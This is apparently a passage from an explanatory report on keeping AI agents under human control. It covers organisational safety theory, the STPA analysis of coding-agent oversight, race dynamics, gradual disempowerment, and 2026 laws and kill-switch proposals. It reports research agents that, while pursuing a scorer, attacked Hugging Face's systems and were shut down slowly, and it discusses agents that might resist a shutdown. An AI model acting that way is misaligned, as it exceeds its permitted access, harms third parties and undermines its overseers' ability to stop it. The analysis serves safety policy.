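But no theorem implies that the breach was inevitable. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and OpenAI could have stopped the test at any point because the agents depended on its computers. Hugging Face couldn't switch the agents off, but it forced them out by cutting their access. The shutdown was slower than it should have been. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found another version six days later.

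The incident is also a poor test of whether people can stop an agent that is trying to stay on. These agents were trying to beat a scorer, and METR doesn't know why many of the most important ones stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It is still unclear whether a more capable group would have prepared for a shutdown.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Each of these causes could easily recur. Companies will also keep running new models with some safeguards off to find out what the models can do. Those tests therefore need stronger containment than finished products do.

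## Whether organisations and laws keep the conditions for control in place

A company can install monitors, sandboxes and stop mechanisms, but its staff have to maintain them and use them even when a deadline is near or a rival is ahead. Researchers who study dangerous industries disagree about how reliably any organisation can do this.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand, which Perrow called complex interaction. The technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads fast and there is little slack to stop it.

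One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They also concluded from another instrument that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

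Perrow thought no organisation could be well suited to running a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires them to immediately follow a plan made in advance. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The carriers seemed to avoid Perrow's dilemma. Their crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority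 and the duty to suspend flight operations if he saw a danger. Crews also trained constantly and checked one another's work.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose US nuclear weapons, which looked like a good case for the Berkeley group because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many near misses in the archives. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed aircraft until an officer drove out flashing his headlights to stop them.

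Sagan also found that backups could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 that bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. A nuclear explosion there would have looked like the kind of attack the crew was meant to report.

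Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that organisations could eliminate accidents, only that a few did far better than expected. The two theories are hard to test against each other because Perrow's side can count the bear as a near-disaster while La Porte's counts the officer in the car as a success. But Sagan's archival evidence shows that a clean record can owe a lot to luck, which matters for any AI company that cites its own record.

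### Where AI development falls

Perrow classed research and development firms with universities, as complex but loosely coupled, so people could usually wait a few days to deal with a failed experiment. AI agents are tightening the coupling, because they can run experiments, share results and build on one another's work faster than anyone reviews it.

In the typical AI company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct, the same policies shape how engineers use coding agents, what the agents may do, how reviewers check the code and when monitors raise an alert. If those policies become lax, all four safeguards weaken together. Monitoring takes place after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has merged the code. When the company switches to a new model, the agents' abilities change immediately, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model.

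However, AI companies choose much of this coupling, whereas physics dictates it in a reactor core. A company could refuse to merge any code until the monitor has reported, or test new monitors before it switches models. Either would restore some slack but slow the work. It could also copy the aircraft carriers' rule that anyone may stop the work, which takes almost no effort to adopt. The carriers' other habits are harder to copy, because crews perfected them by repeating the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changed slowly, while AI companies replace their most dangerous equipment every few months.

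### Treating the organisation as a control system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this debate pays too much attention to reliability. Parts can all work as designed and still cause an accident together. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its leg sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and its software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

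Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an organisation is a hierarchy of control loops. Legislators constrain regulators, regulators constrain managers, managers constrain engineers, and engineers constrain the machine. Information about what is happening has to travel back up. Carlucci and colleagues apply the method to a company's coding agent in four steps, which look like this for the hazard that the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene:

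1. **Define the losses, hazards and constraints.** The loss is that people no longer control the company's code and infrastructure. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action in time. If they can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.
2. **Draw the control structure.** A safety team can stop the agent or replace its output. An engineer can instruct it, change its permissions or stop it. The agent writes code and runs commands.
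3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it when it isn't needed, because it comes too early or too late, or because it lasts too long or not long enough. The safety team's stop command is unsafe if it arrives after the agent has done the damage.
4. **Ask how each one could happen.** The alert may sit in a queue. The team may see the problem but need approval, or expect somebody else to act. Staff may know that they should stop the agent but fear what it will cost them. Or a run of harmless alarms may have taught them to wait.

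Carlucci and colleagues list a stop that comes too late under a different hazard, safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, but it fits this hazard at least as well. In the earlier example of harm that doubles every five minutes, the time budget was about 50 minutes. If the monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert and two managers then take 15 minutes each, one after the other, to approve the stop, the command arrives about ten minutes late. Every person and device has worked as the company intended, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

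System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies ways that humans could lose control but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 scenarios and sort them into about 30 groups, and they expect that other analysts would produce different lists. Barrett and colleagues developed a related framework that so far covers only simple control loops. They plan to address systems that have no single controller, or whose agents modify their own training, in later work.

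Carlucci and colleagues reviewed companies' public safety documents and found that the companies claimed the power to pause or restrict a model but named nobody who held it. The companies did name someone who could widen a model's use before an audit was complete, but nobody who could narrow it. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, every sailor knows who can stop the flights. The companies may well have people with these powers and not say so.

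### The race to be first

Someone with the power to pause a model may still hesitate if a rival will use the time to get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus *s*. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

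A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up can just overtake by choosing *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

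*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a level of precaution equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1 (full precautions). With total enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster with total enmity and μ = 2, meaning that teams can differ in capability by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

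| Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, mainly because the leader's advantage shrinks. Letting teams know how capable their rivals are also makes it more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut precautions. In this example, that knowledge matters a lot with two teams and hardly at all with ten. When enmity is very low, extra teams can make the race safer, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions and still stay ahead.

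These results depend on strong assumptions. There is one race with one winner, precautions benefit a team only by lowering the risk of disaster, and the teams can't make agreements. Real AI companies sell competing products year after year, and one that causes an accident may lose customers while its rivals carry on. That gives companies more reason for caution than the teams in the model have. But the model also assumes that teams judge the risk of disaster correctly, and a company that underestimates the risk will take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

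The model also leaves out regulators. If a law could make every team take full precautions, the chance of disaster in the model would fall to zero and the most capable team would still win. The model therefore provides at least as strong a case for binding rules as for pessimism.

### Industries that compete under safety rules

Airlines are the best evidence that such rules can work. The United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules, so airlines had to compete much harder on price but weren't free to save money by skipping maintenance. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and navigation explain part of the improvement, but the increase in competition clearly didn't prevent it.

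At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, industry self-policing seems to have worked much better once the plant's owner had seen that a regulator would close it. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any plant threatened them all. The institute criticised Peach Bottom for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The owner's top executives left the following year, after a scathing letter from the institute.

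Competition can also weaken a regulator's oversight. Boeing rushed the design of the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification, including work on the function that later caused two crashes.

AI regulators would start from a weaker position than aviation regulators. Engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an agent will stay within its limits. An aircraft design also stays in service for decades, while the next AI model may arrive before the regulator has finished with the current one. Aviation learned many of its rules from crashes, which is reasonable only if every accident is small enough to recover from.

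### Losing control without a failure

People might gradually lose control even if every AI system is subject to strict safety rules. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work, run the companies and staff the offices, institutions will need people less and face much less pressure to treat them well.

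Each step in replacing people with AI can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that replaces its managers with cheaper and better AI managers, for example, will beat one that doesn't. The steps also reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI can use their growing wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer relies on income tax has less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which often answer less to their citizens than states that have to tax them. People could lose control in this way even if no AI system disobeyed an order and every stop mechanism worked.

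Critics can reply that people will still own the companies and elect the governments, and that AI advisers could help ordinary citizens keep watch on both. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes and property rights would remain effective once people had lost the economic and military importance that helped to win them. There is little direct evidence either way. The mechanism is plausible and parts of it are already familiar, but the loss of control would be permanent only if people failed to notice the change, or found it too hard to reverse, in many institutions at once. Reversal does tend to get harder as dependence grows, as in the earlier example of the company that could no longer afford to switch off its purchasing agent.

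Carlucci and colleagues describe how human control could weaken inside a single company. In their account, agents write code, engineers merge it, and other agents use it as a model for new code. After some months, the tests and documentation reflect the agents' judgement, including any consistent mistakes, so agents increasingly set the standard by which agents are judged. Reviewers also read an agent's explanation along with its code, and even careful reviewers tend to check whether the two match. Meanwhile, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from public documents and haven't confirmed that they occur. They suggest that companies give auditors regular figures, such as the time from alert to intervention and the number of agents' code changes per reviewer,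 because a one-off inspection would miss a slow decline.

### Who must be able to stop an AI system

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing the conditions for control into law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits and monitor, override and stop them. It also requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", as quoted in *Regulating AI Agents*.

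The EU AI Act doesn't ensure that people have time to respond, or even that they use the oversight mechanism. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that developers must design oversight measures, but the companies that use the systems have no clear duty to implement them. Those companies must still assign competent people to oversight and suspend a system when certain risks arise. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category to which these duties apply, because the category depends mainly on a system's intended use, in areas such as education or justice. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models names loss of control as a risk but doesn't discuss emergency stops for models.

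The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. At METR's estimated rate of progress, time horizons would double between three and four times in the year before the earlier of these two new dates.

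American state laws have focused on making AI developers disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally, including models that evade oversight. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

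These duties improve feedback to people outside the company, but they do much less for the other part of a control loop, the ability to intervene. A report that arrives 72 hours later may help prevent a repeat, but it can't stop the agent it describes. Publishing a framework or hiring an auditor doesn't give anyone a faster way to halt a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have the ability to shut it down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

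### Voluntary promises in Washington

At the federal level, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have made promises instead. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
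- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor who checks them independently;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

In Leveson's terms, the accord adds feedback at each level of the company and gives the board responsibility for acting on it. The external audit also addresses one condition for automatic protection, that somebody regularly tests the safeguards. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The four layers also don't specify who may halt a model, or how quickly.

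The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The nuclear industry's institute also began as a voluntary arrangement, but a regulator could already close its members' plants.

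### Who may order a stop

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require some AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing.

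A House bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran would require kill switches for frontier AI. The Department of Homeland Security could order their use after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers: a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

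The bill would therefore settle who must be able to stop a model and who may order a stop, but it would do less to ensure that the stop comes in time. Waiting for ten deaths or $100 million in damage would use up most or all of the time budget for many hazards, so early action would depend on the loss-of-control trigger. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. That definition is broad enough to allow an early order, but officials would first have to hear about the action and consult two other departments. For a hazard that grows within minutes, the bill would help mainly by requiring the company to have a working switch of its own.

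The fines may also be too small for the largest companies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the ability to stop a model and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger fine would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company with $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay it with about a seventh of that. The bill also can't recall weights that a developer has already published. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would settle the details, and if the final rules cover only models in public use, they would miss research models such as the one behind most of the July attack. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes a 6 August interview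 in which Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

The US government had already forced a stop in June 2026 without any such law. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone on 12 June. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode shows that a government can get a model withdrawn when the developer runs it on servers it controls and cooperates. It also shows a drawback of using a law written for another purpose, since an order about foreigners cut off American users too.

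The British government has refused to take a power like the one in the Kill Switch Act. It could still ask a company to shut down an agent, or try to order it to under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. That Act lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers would have to show that existing law might not be enough, and the regulations would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them. No company has to keep a working shutdown switch in case of such an order, and officials would be drafting the order while the agent was still running.
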